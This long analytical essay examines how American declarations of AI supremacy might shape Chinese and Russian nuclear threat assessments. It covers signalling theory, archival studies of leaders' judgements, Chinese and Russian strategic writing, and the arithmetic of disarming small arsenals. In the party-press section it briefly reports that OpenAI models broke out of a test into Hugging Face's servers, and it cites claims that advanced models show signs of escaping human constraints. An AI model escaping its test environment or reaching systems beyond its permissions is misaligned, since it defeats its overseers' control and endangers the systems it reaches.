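These motives weaken a declaration as evidence, because peaceful and aggressive speakers share them. If nearly every American politician promises to win the AI race, a Chinese analyst learns little from hearing one more do so. But how much less weight a listener should give a declaration depends on the speaker. A wish to impress investors can explain a company head's essay much better than an order from the secretary of war to combatant commanders. The weight a listener actually gives it also depends on how well they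 understand American politics. A reader in Beijing may misread a line written for a budget hearing as a strategic plan.

A boast can also have unintended consequences. A politician who called for dominance only to win an election may later find it politically damaging to accept parity with China. This would be an accidental version of Fearon's "tied hands". Trager describes a related possibility raised by Jervis, in which a state professes hostility it does not feel, its rival reacts, and that reaction makes hostile measures worthwhile for the first state.

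### A worked example

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that another government is expansionist, meaning that it would use a decisive lead to coerce others, and an 80% chance that it only wants to be secure. Suppose also that expansionists declare a goal of supremacy 90% of the time, and that security-seekers do so 60% of the time for domestic reasons. Out of 100 such governments, 18 of the 20 expansionists and 48 of the 80 security-seekers would make the declaration. Since 18 of those 66 governments are expansionist, hearing the declaration raises the rival's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

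The calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(expansionist, given a declaration) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

If only 20% of security-seekers declare the aim, 16 of them and 18 expansionists will have declared it. The rival's estimate that it faces an expansionist government then rises to 18 in 34, or about 53%.

Suppose the rival loses 1 unit by arming and 4 units if an expansionist catches it unprepared. If *p* is its estimate of the probability that the speaker is expansionist, staying unarmed carries an expected loss of 4*p*, so the rival arms when *p* is above 25%. A rise in *p* from 20% to 27% would therefore lead it to arm, even though it still thinks the speaker is probably not expansionist.

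| Assumption about speakers | Expansionists who declare | Security-seekers who declare | Estimate after a declaration | Expected cost of staying unarmed | Does the rival arm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless boasting is common | 90% | 60% | 27% | 1.09 | Yes |
| Harmless boasting is rare | 90% | 20% | 53% | 2.12 | Yes |
| Both kinds boast equally often | 90% | 90% | 20% | 0.80 | No |
| Most expansionists hide their aims | 30% | 60% | 11% | 0.44 | No |

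The last row applies Trager's point about concealment. If expansionists usually hide their aims, a declaration is evidence that the speaker is harmless.

These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. The weak signal changes the rival's decision only because the rival started just below its threshold for arming. A rival that started at 10% would move to 14% and stay unarmed, and one that started at 30% would have armed without any signal. The result also depends on the payoffs. Under the payoffs Yoder and Haynes use, a benign state needs at least 50% trust to cooperate. It would keep cooperating after the weak signal, which would leave its trust at 73%, but would stop after the strong one, which would leave it at 47%.

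Higher stakes can make a declaration matter less. A state that loses its nuclear deterrent might lose far more than four times the cost of protecting it. If the loss were 20 times the cost, the rival would arm at any estimate above 5%, so at 20% it would already be arming. A declaration could then change only how much and how fast it armed. Real governments mostly face that choice, since all the nuclear powers already spend money protecting their weapons.

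### What leaders and intelligence services actually use

The example assumes that governments treat statements as evidence and revise their estimates in proportion. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist then at Princeton, examines what governments actually do. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials. It covers how the United States judged the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, and how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s.

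Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers infer an adversary's intentions. One was that they look at its military strength, and another was that they look at costly actions such as invasions and treaties. The evidence best fitted her own explanation, selective attention, which was that leaders and intelligence services look at different things. Leaders notice vivid information, especially from personal meetings, and interpret it through what they already believe. Intelligence services rely on what they know how to measure, which is usually weapons.

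In the British case, Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, took Germany's declared aims seriously. By mid-1934 he had concluded that Hitler was determined to change the borders of eastern Europe, and soon. His evidence included Germany's past actions, Hitler's writings and speeches, and daily German broadcasts and teaching. He urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves". Vansittart was already more suspicious of Germany than most of them, so the German statements may have confirmed his view more than they formed it.

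Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister from 1937, trusted a friendly statement over hostile ones, the reverse of what the argument about hostile statements predicts. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler would keep a promise. He believed a private promise that Hitler gave up nothing to make, despite Hitler's years of published ambition and warnings from colleagues who pointed to his broken promises. He changed his mind only when Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939. A hostile statement may deserve more belief than a friendly one, but a leader who wants peace and trusts his own judgement of people may still believe the friendly one.

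In the American cases too, how officials interpreted Soviet conduct depended on what they already believed. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, sent the president a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant. He based his assessment on Soviet "behavior and statements", and the table did not mention Soviet military strength. By early 1979 he was convinced that the Soviet Union was expansionist. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw the same conduct as opportunism and kept that view even after the invasion of Afghanistan. The invasion changed Carter's mind, partly because he felt that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had betrayed the understanding they had reached in Vienna six months earlier.

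Ten years later, personal meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, his decision to withdraw from Afghanistan and his political reforms helped persuade Reagan that Soviet aims had changed. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987, saw no reason to revise his opinion. The example's smooth change from 20% to 27% doesn't describe any of these men well, since Vance and Weinberger hardly changed their views and Carter changed his all at once.

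Intelligence services judged intentions differently from the leaders they served. American agencies based their estimates of Soviet intentions in both periods mainly on Soviet military power, and did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan had. George Tenet, a former director of central intelligence, said his profession was "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". Britain's chiefs of staff likewise judged the chance of war from the pace of German rearmament.

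Yarhi-Milo's findings support the first step of the argument for some leaders, who paid attention to statements even when the speaker risked nothing by making them. The findings give much less support to the idea that intelligence analysts raise their estimates because of a speech. If China and Russia work in a similar way, a declaration of AI supremacy is more likely to affect a leader who already suspects the United States than the analysts who count American submarines and interceptors. Yarhi-Milo also found that leaders do not always assume the worst about an adversary, so they will not necessarily interpret a vague threat in the most fearful way.

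Applying her work to Beijing or Moscow involves some guesswork. All of her cases concern Western democracies, because undemocratic states have not released enough records. She also left out public statements that can make it hard for a leader to back down, which would include many presidential declarations. The article does not examine how the leaders' judgements affected decisions about arms.

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used statistical methods on more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 to compare how public statements, private messages and material actions shaped the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Material actions had the most influence, and public statements, which were harder to interpret, had the least. Soviet resolve over Berlin was a narrower matter than a country's long-term aims, but the ranking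 suggests that a Chinese leader would learn more from American deployments, or from a private conversation with the president, than from another speech about winning the AI race.

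## How do Chinese and Russian strategists read American aims for AI?

Chinese specialists have written a good deal about American military AI. They worry mainly that it could find China's nuclear missiles, speed up an American attack or help shoot down the missiles that survive. They say little about AGI. The Communist Party's press discusses superintelligence, but mostly as something that might escape human control. Russian officials have talked mainly about Russia's need for military AI, and there is very little public evidence of what they think about American plans for AGI.

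These sources differ in authority. A white paper states the Chinese government's position. Researchers at a military academy may advise planners, but their articles are not official policy. University scholars usually know less about secret programmes and can speculate more freely. Articles in party newspapers are meant to persuade.

### The New York Times review

Chinese researchers have warned that AI could help American forces detect, track and hit China's missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). China has roughly 620 warheads. Stanciuc describes a review of Chinese military thinking about AI by Chris Buckley, published in The New York Times on 23 November 2026. Buckley read more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoke to experts and former American officials.

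Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, the Chinese armed forces' leading research academy, studied AI in American nuclear decision-making. They wrote that the United States could shorten the process from the "traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". They were describing a possibility, and their statement is not evidence that American commanders can already decide that quickly.

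The figure is how long the Americans would take to decide, not how much warning China would get. It matters most for missiles on trucks. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher, which then drives off at 40 kilometres an hour, and an American missile needs 30 minutes to arrive. Cutting the decision from 20 minutes to 90 seconds reduces how far the launcher can get before the warhead lands from about 33 kilometres to 21, which shrinks the area where it might be by about 60%. The remaining area is still nearly 1,400 square kilometres, far more than one warhead could cover. A quick decision would therefore threaten the launcher much more if American sensors could also follow it while the missile was in flight.

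*بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026), an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, gives a more dramatic account of the same review. In its version, the academy's researchers feared that American algorithms would combine satellite, radar and other sensor data so fast that Chinese leaders would have to launch on warning or risk losing the whole arsenal. Al Bayan mixed Buckley's findings with other reporting, so it is less certain that the researchers put the choice so starkly.

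Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst who studies China's nuclear strategy, told Buckley that Beijing sees AI as making it much harder for its missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), wrote to the newspaper that the risks weigh heavily in Beijing. Sun is closer to the Chinese debate than Brown, but he is an academic and was writing for American readers.

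Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry. His comment is more relevant to declarations of supremacy than the others are, because Amodei and others want to preserve that lead. But Stokes was talking about the lead itself, which China would know about even if no American had promised to widen it.

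More than 100 studies show that the concern is common among Chinese researchers, but a newspaper's selection cannot show what share of all Chinese writing it represents or whether Xi Jinping agrees. Some of the warnings were also about China's own plans. According to Al Bayan, two Chinese military institutes cautioned in a 2026 study that if commanders relied on AI too quickly, AI could amplify false data in a crisis and lead them into catastrophic decisions. The same research community is working on AI for China's own use, including ways to help its missiles get past defences.

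### The academic argument about a first strike

In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), Ding Yi of the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University examined how American military AI affects strategic stability between the United States and China. They divided stability into crisis stability, which is high when neither side would gain much by striking first, and arms-race stability, which is high when one side can improve its weapons without driving the other to expand its arsenal.

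Ding and Jiang argued that AI weakens crisis stability by improving American offence and defence at once. It helps American bombers and missiles get through Chinese defences, and it helps reconnaissance systems find Chinese launch sites and missile submarines. For defence, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency is using machine learning to track targets and tell warheads from decoys. Like the critics of George W. Bush's missile defence plans, they considered offence and defence together and concluded that the combination would give the United States a stronger motive to strike first.

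Some of their examples are weaker than the argument. They mention Pathfinder, a system that analyses data from the radars guarding North America's northern approaches, but by their own account it has so far proved able to detect and track small drones, which is much easier than stopping a nuclear missile.

Ding and Jiang also doubted the American promise to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. They expected the human to approve whatever the machine recommended, because time would be short and people tend to trust machines too much. They pointed to Israeli operators of Lavender, an AI targeting system used in Gaza, who said they did little more than approve its choices. On speed, they cited an American magazine's report that a university team had cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds, but did not link that result to any nuclear system.

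The machine's recommendation could be wrong for several reasons. Engineers have few real nuclear crises to train a system on. An enemy could feed it false radar signals. Some bases hold both nuclear and conventional weapons, so the system might mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. Ding and Jiang added that American developers who see China as an enemy may build that assumption into their software, making it more likely to recommend an attack. American attitudes could do harm in this way even if no Chinese official ever heard an American speech.

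On arms races, Ding and Jiang expected China to respond with missiles that are easier to move and hide, and with weapons against American surveillance and command systems. They called the result a "security dilemma". Drawing on the Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin, they wrote that a government arms in response to the threat it perceives, which may be larger than the real one. Citing Jervis, they added that rivals react strongly to signs of offensive intent and are calmed by signs of defensive intent. This reasoning implies that declaring supremacy as a goal should worsen the dilemma, but Ding and Jiang did not apply it to American speeches.

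The article states at the start that the United States wants to keep "absolute" military superiority and hegemony, but it quotes no American who said so. The American statements it does cite are mostly about programmes. For example, it cites General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, who thought AI would play an important part in the next nuclear command system, and a 2018 Reuters report about a secret Pentagon programme to find hidden nuclear missiles. The article starts by assuming the worst about American aims, so another declaration of supremacy would have added little. New information about a sensor might have mattered more.

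Chinese scholars held these fears well before the recent American declarations. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, described a 2018 CISS report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng. Chen and Zhu argued that AI could upset the nuclear balance by making retaliation less credible, even if it could not destroy a whole arsenal. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had made both China and Russia more worried about their ability to strike back. A decisive advantage in Goldstein and Salib's sense would require much more than making retaliation less credible.

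Chen and Zhu suggested addressing the problem with stronger silos, deception and methods of fooling the other side's recognition software. They also thought better reconnaissance could calm governments that would otherwise have to guess at each other's intentions. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University similarly argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and help inspectors check arms control agreements.

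Other Chinese writers are less concerned with an American strike. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (2024), a study of AI in American military strategy, Liu and Li expected AI to weaken nuclear deterrence because AI spreads easily and its use is hard to trace. *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI*, published in July 2026 by CISS, Sun's centre at Tsinghua, leaves open whether AI will strengthen stability or increase the risk of miscalculation as decisions become faster and military operations easier to observe.

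American and Chinese experts whose dialogue helps to inform official talks warned in September of a more immediate danger. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). This could happen even if the two countries had equally good AI.

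Saalman cautioned that these Chinese analyses draw heavily on Western, especially American, writing. For example, Ding and Jiang relied on a 2015 article by two American scholars for their account of how American drones could drop sensors near mobile missiles. When a Chinese article warns about American tracking, it can be hard to tell whether the author knows something independently or is repeating an American argument. Jervis suspected something similar about Soviet beliefs in the 1970s. American strategic writing may therefore alarm China even when American politicians say nothing, although the writing that reaches these scholars is more often about sensors than about supremacy.

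### From researchers to leaders

The beliefs of China's leaders are harder to establish, and two specialists have stressed different motives. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, concluded from Chinese-language sources that China is expanding its arsenal mainly out of concern about whether its weapons could survive an American counterforce strike and penetrate missile defences. If so, the leaders' views would be close to those of the researchers whom Buckley read.

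Tong Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) puts more weight on politics. In Zhao's account, Chinese leaders see the United States as hostile to China's rise and hope that a larger arsenal will make Washington accept it, though they have not worked out exactly how. Both accounts can be partly true, but they differ on how much American rhetoric matters. An American promise of dominance will matter more to leaders who are trying to judge how hostile Washington is than to leaders who fear for particular missiles, who will mainly want to know what American sensors can do.

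### The Chinese government's position

In November 2025, the Chinese government complained in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) that "a certain country seeks absolute strategic superiority" by adding to its weapons, raising combat readiness and setting blocs against each other. The passage does not name the country, but the description clearly refers to the United States, since it includes withdrawing from arms agreements and placing missiles in the Asia-Pacific. "Absolute strategic superiority" is the closest official Chinese phrase to a decisive advantage.

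The next paragraph lists AI with outer space and cyberspace. The government wrote that military uses of these technologies, together with better missile defence, were "reshaping the traditional strategic offense-defense dynamic". Ding and Jiang use the same language in their argument. The government treats AI here as one of several technologies that affect the balance between attack and defence. The White House had published its plan for global AI "dominance" four months earlier, but the Chinese government did not mention it in these passages.

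The improvements China lists for its own forces are better evidence of what it fears than the adjectives it uses. The government named early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid response and survivability. Penetration would counter missile defence, survivability would protect against an attack on the launchers, and early warning would give China more time to react. China would have reason to want all five against ordinary American weapons, whether or not it believed in AGI.

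The government also said it built nuclear weapons to resist "nuclear threats and blackmail", a purpose Zhang traces to the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s. Given this history, the government could easily see an AI lead that let the United States dictate terms as a new form of blackmail, though it did not make that connection when it discussed AI and strategic stability.

Beijing has committed itself to the view that declared intentions matter. In the white paper it argued that, in present conditions, "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance", and gave as an example its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. This position suits Beijing because it keeps the size of its arsenal secret. But since it asks others to trust its stated intentions, it cannot easily dismiss American ones as empty talk.

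Chinese state media have accused the United States of seeking absolute superiority on grounds unrelated to AI. In January 2026 a commentary on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, traced the ambition to the end of the Cold War and cited America's withdrawals from arms treaties. It also argued that the "Star Wars" missile defence programme had been meant partly to exhaust the Soviet economy. American declarations about AI may therefore strengthen a long-established view of American aims that readers already had.

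### Superintelligence in the party press

In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much more alarming account of AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the problems of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warned that in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

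Qing Yuan presented superintelligence as a danger that no country could handle alone, rather than as an American weapon. Qing Yuan warned that AI command systems shorten the time for military decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan also criticised "certain countries" for export controls, exclusive groupings and turning AI into a national security issue, and argued that this had reduced trust between major powers and made it hard for them to cooperate on controlling military AI.

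Eleven days later, a follow-up on Qiushi's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), urged governments to stop treating AI as a weapon and to begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. It also opposed any country putting its own security above that of others. That objection could apply to a declared goal of supremacy, but the article did not direct it at any particular statement.

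Zhong Yan (2026) addressed AGI itself in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Amodei later cited the same incident. Zhong Yan's commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. It reported Elon Musk's view that people might be unable to control AGI once they had built it, and blamed American policy for following the market and paying too little attention to safety. A reader who fears losing control of AGI might be alarmed less by the word "dominance" in Hegseth's memorandum than by his remark that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

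These writers had diplomatic reasons to emphasise a shared danger. China had just founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Qing Yuan presented it as a response to what poorer countries wanted. An essay about China's vulnerable missiles would not have helped that campaign. The warning of an existential threat may still be sincere, since the author could have argued for Chinese leadership without it.

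At least one Chinese commentator sees American AI policy as ambitious but inconsistent. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a commentary on the global development of AI, wrote that Washington treats AI as an important tool of national security and wants to consolidate its competitive advantage, citing a $500 billion computing project as evidence. But Zhou also saw a deep contradiction in a government that reportedly used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran while its defence department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

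### AGI or particular weapons?

| Source | Kind of source | Danger described | View of AGI or American superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy of Military Science researchers | Military research | American nuclear decisions in 90 seconds or less | The quoted passage is about speed |
| Ding and Jiang | Academic opinion | Better reconnaissance, missile defence and faster decisions | Assume a drive for absolute military superiority and do not discuss AGI |
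| Chen and Zhu | Academic opinion | Tracking of mobile launchers | AI could weaken retaliation without removing it |
| China's State Council Information Office | Official position | Military AI, alongside missile defence, space and cyber weapons | Accuses an unnamed country of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" |
| Qing Yuan | Party journal | Faster command and mistakes by algorithms | Superintelligence might threaten everyone |
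| Zhong Yan | Party journal's website | AI agents that break out of tests | AGI might escape control |

The Chinese government accuses the United States of wanting superiority, and party writers fear that AI could escape control. None of the sources in the table combines these concerns into Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which an American superintelligence disarms China. The detailed nuclear fears are about finding missiles, making decisions quickly and intercepting any missiles that survive a first strike.

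This is reasonable evidence that Chinese specialists care more about specific uses of AI than about AGI itself, but there are other explanations. A planner who feared an American superintelligence might not say so, because admitting that the deterrent could fail would invite pressure. Academic writing also lags behind the technology. Ding and Jiang published in early 2025, when American models were much weaker than they are now.

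The distinction may also matter less in practice than it seems. If AGI could do the work of thousands of engineers, a Chinese planner might first notice better tracking and better interceptors. A planner who fears these is already worrying about part of what AGI could bring, whether or not they use the term. But they can look for evidence of a new sensor and prepare for it, which is harder to do with a promise of superintelligence.

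### Russia's idea of deterrence

Russia approaches AI with a different idea of deterrence from the usual Western one, in which a state deters an attack by threatening to respond. Translators usually render *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie* as "strategic deterrence", but Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, explains that "restraining" or "holding back" is closer. The Russian idea includes active steps to restrain a rival before it acts, in peacetime as well as in war.

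These steps can be nuclear, conventional or non-military. Dmitri Trenin, a member of Russia's Foreign and Defence Policy Council, wrote in 2024 that strategic deterrence covers geopolitics, economics, cyberspace, outer space and cooperation with friendly states. A strategist who thinks this way may see an American AI plan, chip controls and missile defence as parts of one campaign. This is an inference from the doctrine, since Zatsepina did not study Russian reactions to particular American declarations.

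Russian doctrine also relies on ambiguity. In the nuclear policy Vladimir Putin approved in 2024, Russia says it aims to keep an adversary uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of its retaliation. AI that predicted Russian behaviour could reduce this uncertainty even if every Russian missile remained hidden. Ding and Jiang described American experiments that used AI to forecast the movements of submarines and missiles that may carry nuclear warheads. Russian planners would have reason to worry about both the forecasts and the tracking.

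Another Russian concept is reflexive control, which means shaping the information an opponent receives so that the opponent's own reasoning leads it to the choice Russia wants. Someone trained in this tradition might suspect that American talk of supremacy was an attempt to frighten Russia into wasting money. They would then find the talk less believable and the speaker more hostile.

Zatsepina worries most that governments will build such differences into AI systems that advise commanders. Suppose Russia moves missiles during a crisis to warn NATO to stay back. An American system trained on Western ideas of deterrence might interpret the movement as preparation for an attack and recommend a higher alert. A Russian system designed on the assumption that rivals will take the initiative might then interpret the alert as confirmation of hostile plans. This could happen even if both systems worked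 as designed. Zatsepina accepts that AI could in principle improve warning and communication, but thinks this would require more trust than the nuclear powers have in one another.

### Russian statements about AI

Putin made the best-known Russian statement in 2017, when he said that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". Taken literally, this expresses a belief in decisive advantage more sweeping than anything in the American documents of 2025 and 2026. It suggests Putin would not find Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" absurd. But one slogan is weak evidence of how Russia's general staff assesses American AGI projects.

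Later Russian statements were more practical. In 2021 Putin called for AI systems to help commanders make decisions, particularly at the tactical level, because success depended on speed and accuracy. That year experts at a Defence Ministry research centre recommended using AI to analyse the political and military situation when leaders were deciding whether to use nuclear forces, with officials still making the final decision. By December 2022 Putin wanted AI at every level of military decision-making. The Russians quoted here want AI to speed up decisions, and Chinese researchers fear the United States gaining the same ability.

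Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology whom Zatsepina cites, found that Russian officials already feared lagging behind both the United States and China in AI-enabled warfare. Zatsepina compares this fear with the Soviet urge to "catch up and overtake" the United States. If Bendett is right, an American promise to stay ahead would add to the fear, but so would a Chinese breakthrough.

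The most direct evidence of how Moscow reads the West comes from Nadibaidze and Miotto, whom Zatsepina cites. They found in 2023 that Russian leaders describe Western AI and autonomous weapons as direct threats to Russia's security and to strategic stability. This suggests that Moscow fears Western military systems, but it does not show whether Moscow fears AGI in particular. The claim that Russia worries about the tracking of mobile missiles comes from Chen and Zhu, who are Chinese.

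The Russian statements in Zatsepina's article date from 2017 to 2024, so they predate Trump's AI order and Hegseth's memorandum. She does not claim to know how Russia uses AI in its nuclear decisions, much of which is secret. The public record for 2026 adds little. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and called for more dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Al Bayan reported that the announced results did not cover AI in nuclear arsenals. The three leaders may have considered the subject unimportant or been unable to agree on it.

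Outsiders have filled such gaps with their own assumptions before. Many Western analysts believed that Russia planned to exploit a shortage of low-yield American nuclear weapons, expecting Washington would hesitate to answer a small nuclear strike with a much larger one. The analysts Michael Kofman and Anya Fink found no such reasoning in Russia's military doctrine and concluded that Russian planners relied instead on the belief that the United States had less at stake in a distant regional war.

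## Why are states with small nuclear arsenals more sensitive to claims about AI?

Better ways of finding missiles threaten a small arsenal more than a large one, because an attacker needs fewer successes to destroy all of it. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten launchers in a small arsenal is about 35% (0.9^10). For an arsenal of a hundred launchers, it is about 0.003%.

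If AI raised the chance of destroying each launcher to 99%, the attacker would destroy all ten about 90% of the time and all hundred about 37% of the time.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Average survivors out of 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average survivors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1 | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 | 37% | 1 |
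| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

If an attacker has a chance *p* of destroying each of a state's *n* launchers, its chance of destroying all of them is *p*ⁿ. When *p* is high, this depends almost entirely on the average number of survivors, *n*(1 − *p*). If one state has ten times as many launchers as another, and its attacker misses a tenth as often, the two states are therefore about equally likely to lose all their launchers.

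### When launchers fail together

The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. One intelligence or cyber breakthrough could make that assumption false. For instance, an attacker that read the radio traffic between a headquarters and its missile crews might locate all the crews at once. In the extreme case, where the launchers all survive or are all destroyed together, an attack with a 90% chance of destroying one launcher has the same chance of destroying them all, whether there are ten or a hundred.

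A less extreme case gives a similar result. Suppose a new tracking method has an 80% chance of working. If it works, the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher. If the defender has fooled the sensors, that chance falls to 50%. The average chance against each launcher is still about 90%, but the attacker now destroys all ten 79% of the time and all hundred 72% of the time, so the larger arsenal loses most of its advantage. Failure is still worse for the attacker against the larger arsenal, because about 50 of the hundred launchers survive.

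Large nuclear powers keep several kinds of weapon so that a method for finding missile trucks won't also locate submarines. A small state may have one main kind of launcher and a few command links, so a single advance could put most of its arsenal at risk.

A state with a small arsenal may also keep its launchers close together. Wu (2013) points out in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, a study of Chinese nuclear strategy, that the weaker side usually keeps its mobile missiles in garrisons in peacetime and sends them out only for training or in a crisis. If ten launchers share two garrisons, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each garrison, it has an 81% chance of destroying all ten launchers. For this reason, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

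Missile defence helps an attacker most when few enemy missiles survive the attack. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fires four at each incoming warhead and interceptors fail independently, each warhead has about a 4% chance of getting through. The attacker that had only a 35% chance of destroying all ten launchers would then have about a 96% chance of escaping retaliation, assuming one warhead per missile. Against a hundred launchers, an average of ten would survive. Firing at their warheads would take 40 of the 44 interceptors, and at least one warhead would still get through about a third of the time.

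Decoys undermine this calculation. Suppose every missile releases nine balloons that look like its warhead. If one missile survives, the defenders face ten objects and can still fire four interceptors at each. If ten survive, they face a hundred objects and have no interceptor for more than half of them. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) concludes that any country able to build a long-range missile and a warhead to fit it, including North Korea, could also build effective countermeasures. Interceptors in orbit would face the same problem if they attacked after the missiles had released their decoys. A small state can probably defeat missile defence, but if few of its missiles survive, each must carry many more decoys.

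### Could AI make a disarming strike work?

Lieber and Press (2017) argued that computers had already made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. In their view, more accurate weapons had made hardened silos less protective, and major advances in remote sensing had made nuclear forces harder to hide.

According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Lieber and Press's case for tracking trucks assumes that satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft helping to fill the gaps. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 16 kilometres between passes. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* criticises Lieber and Press for also assuming that sensors would keep working in a nuclear war and that the enemy would do nothing to fool them. It is also much harder to follow every truck for as long as an attack takes than to follow one.

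Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost has been the main obstacle to disarming a nuclear state. An attacker has to destroy the state's weapons, intercept any that survive, prevent launch on warning, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks none of this is physically impossible. Radar satellites might detect the wakes of moving submarines, for example, but watching all the oceans would take a great many of them.

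He illustrates the point with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices the defender loses, because it must spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the interceptor might cost $100,000, and the country with better AI could afford to outbuild its rival.

Pimpale's figures do not quite support the conclusion. The example requires the interceptor's price to fall by a factor of 100, but he forecasts in the same article that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. That would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. At two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. If AI eliminated both, costs would fall by a factor of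 two or three. Larger savings would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation. It can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

In his longer study, he imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and estimates that a country would need two to five years to build a disarming force once its AI lead was large enough. In his view, only the United States and China could attempt this, and the tactics would be largely the same against Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. None of those six countries has a strong AI industry of its own, so they could not easily match a leader's falling costs.

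A rival would see 100,000 interceptors being deployed, but Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that it might not see the United States getting better at analysing the satellite data and intercepted signals it already collects. Such improvements matter more to a state with a small arsenal, because finding a few dozen missile trucks could take far less new hardware than finding every Russian submarine.

James Fearon doubts that any of this would give an attacker enough confidence to strike. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. An AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on guesses about the enemy, and its operators could not tell whether its forecast was reliable. Lalwani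 and Winter-Levy make the same point about cyberattacks. Testing malware on a real nuclear command network could look like the start of a war, so the attacker would have to test it on a model built from incomplete knowledge.

Fearon limits his conclusion to states with "well-postured" nuclear forces. A state with ten launchers in two garrisons does not have such a force, and attacking its launchers would involve far fewer steps. His objection about testing still applies, because the attacker would get only one attempt no matter how few targets there were.

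Edward Geist, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, thinks AI may help the side that hides. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, summarises his view that AI could serve as a "fog of war machine", making deception more effective and so preserving deterrence. According to Fearon, Geist also argues that combining data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer when the enemy is adding decoys. Winter-Levy was not sure he would make so strong a claim.

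Decoys appeal to small states because a fake launcher costs less than a real one. If a state with ten real launchers added ninety good decoys, an attacker that could strike all hundred targets would still have a 35% chance of destroying all ten real ones. But it would need ten times as many warheads, and an attacker with too few would have to leave some real launchers alone.

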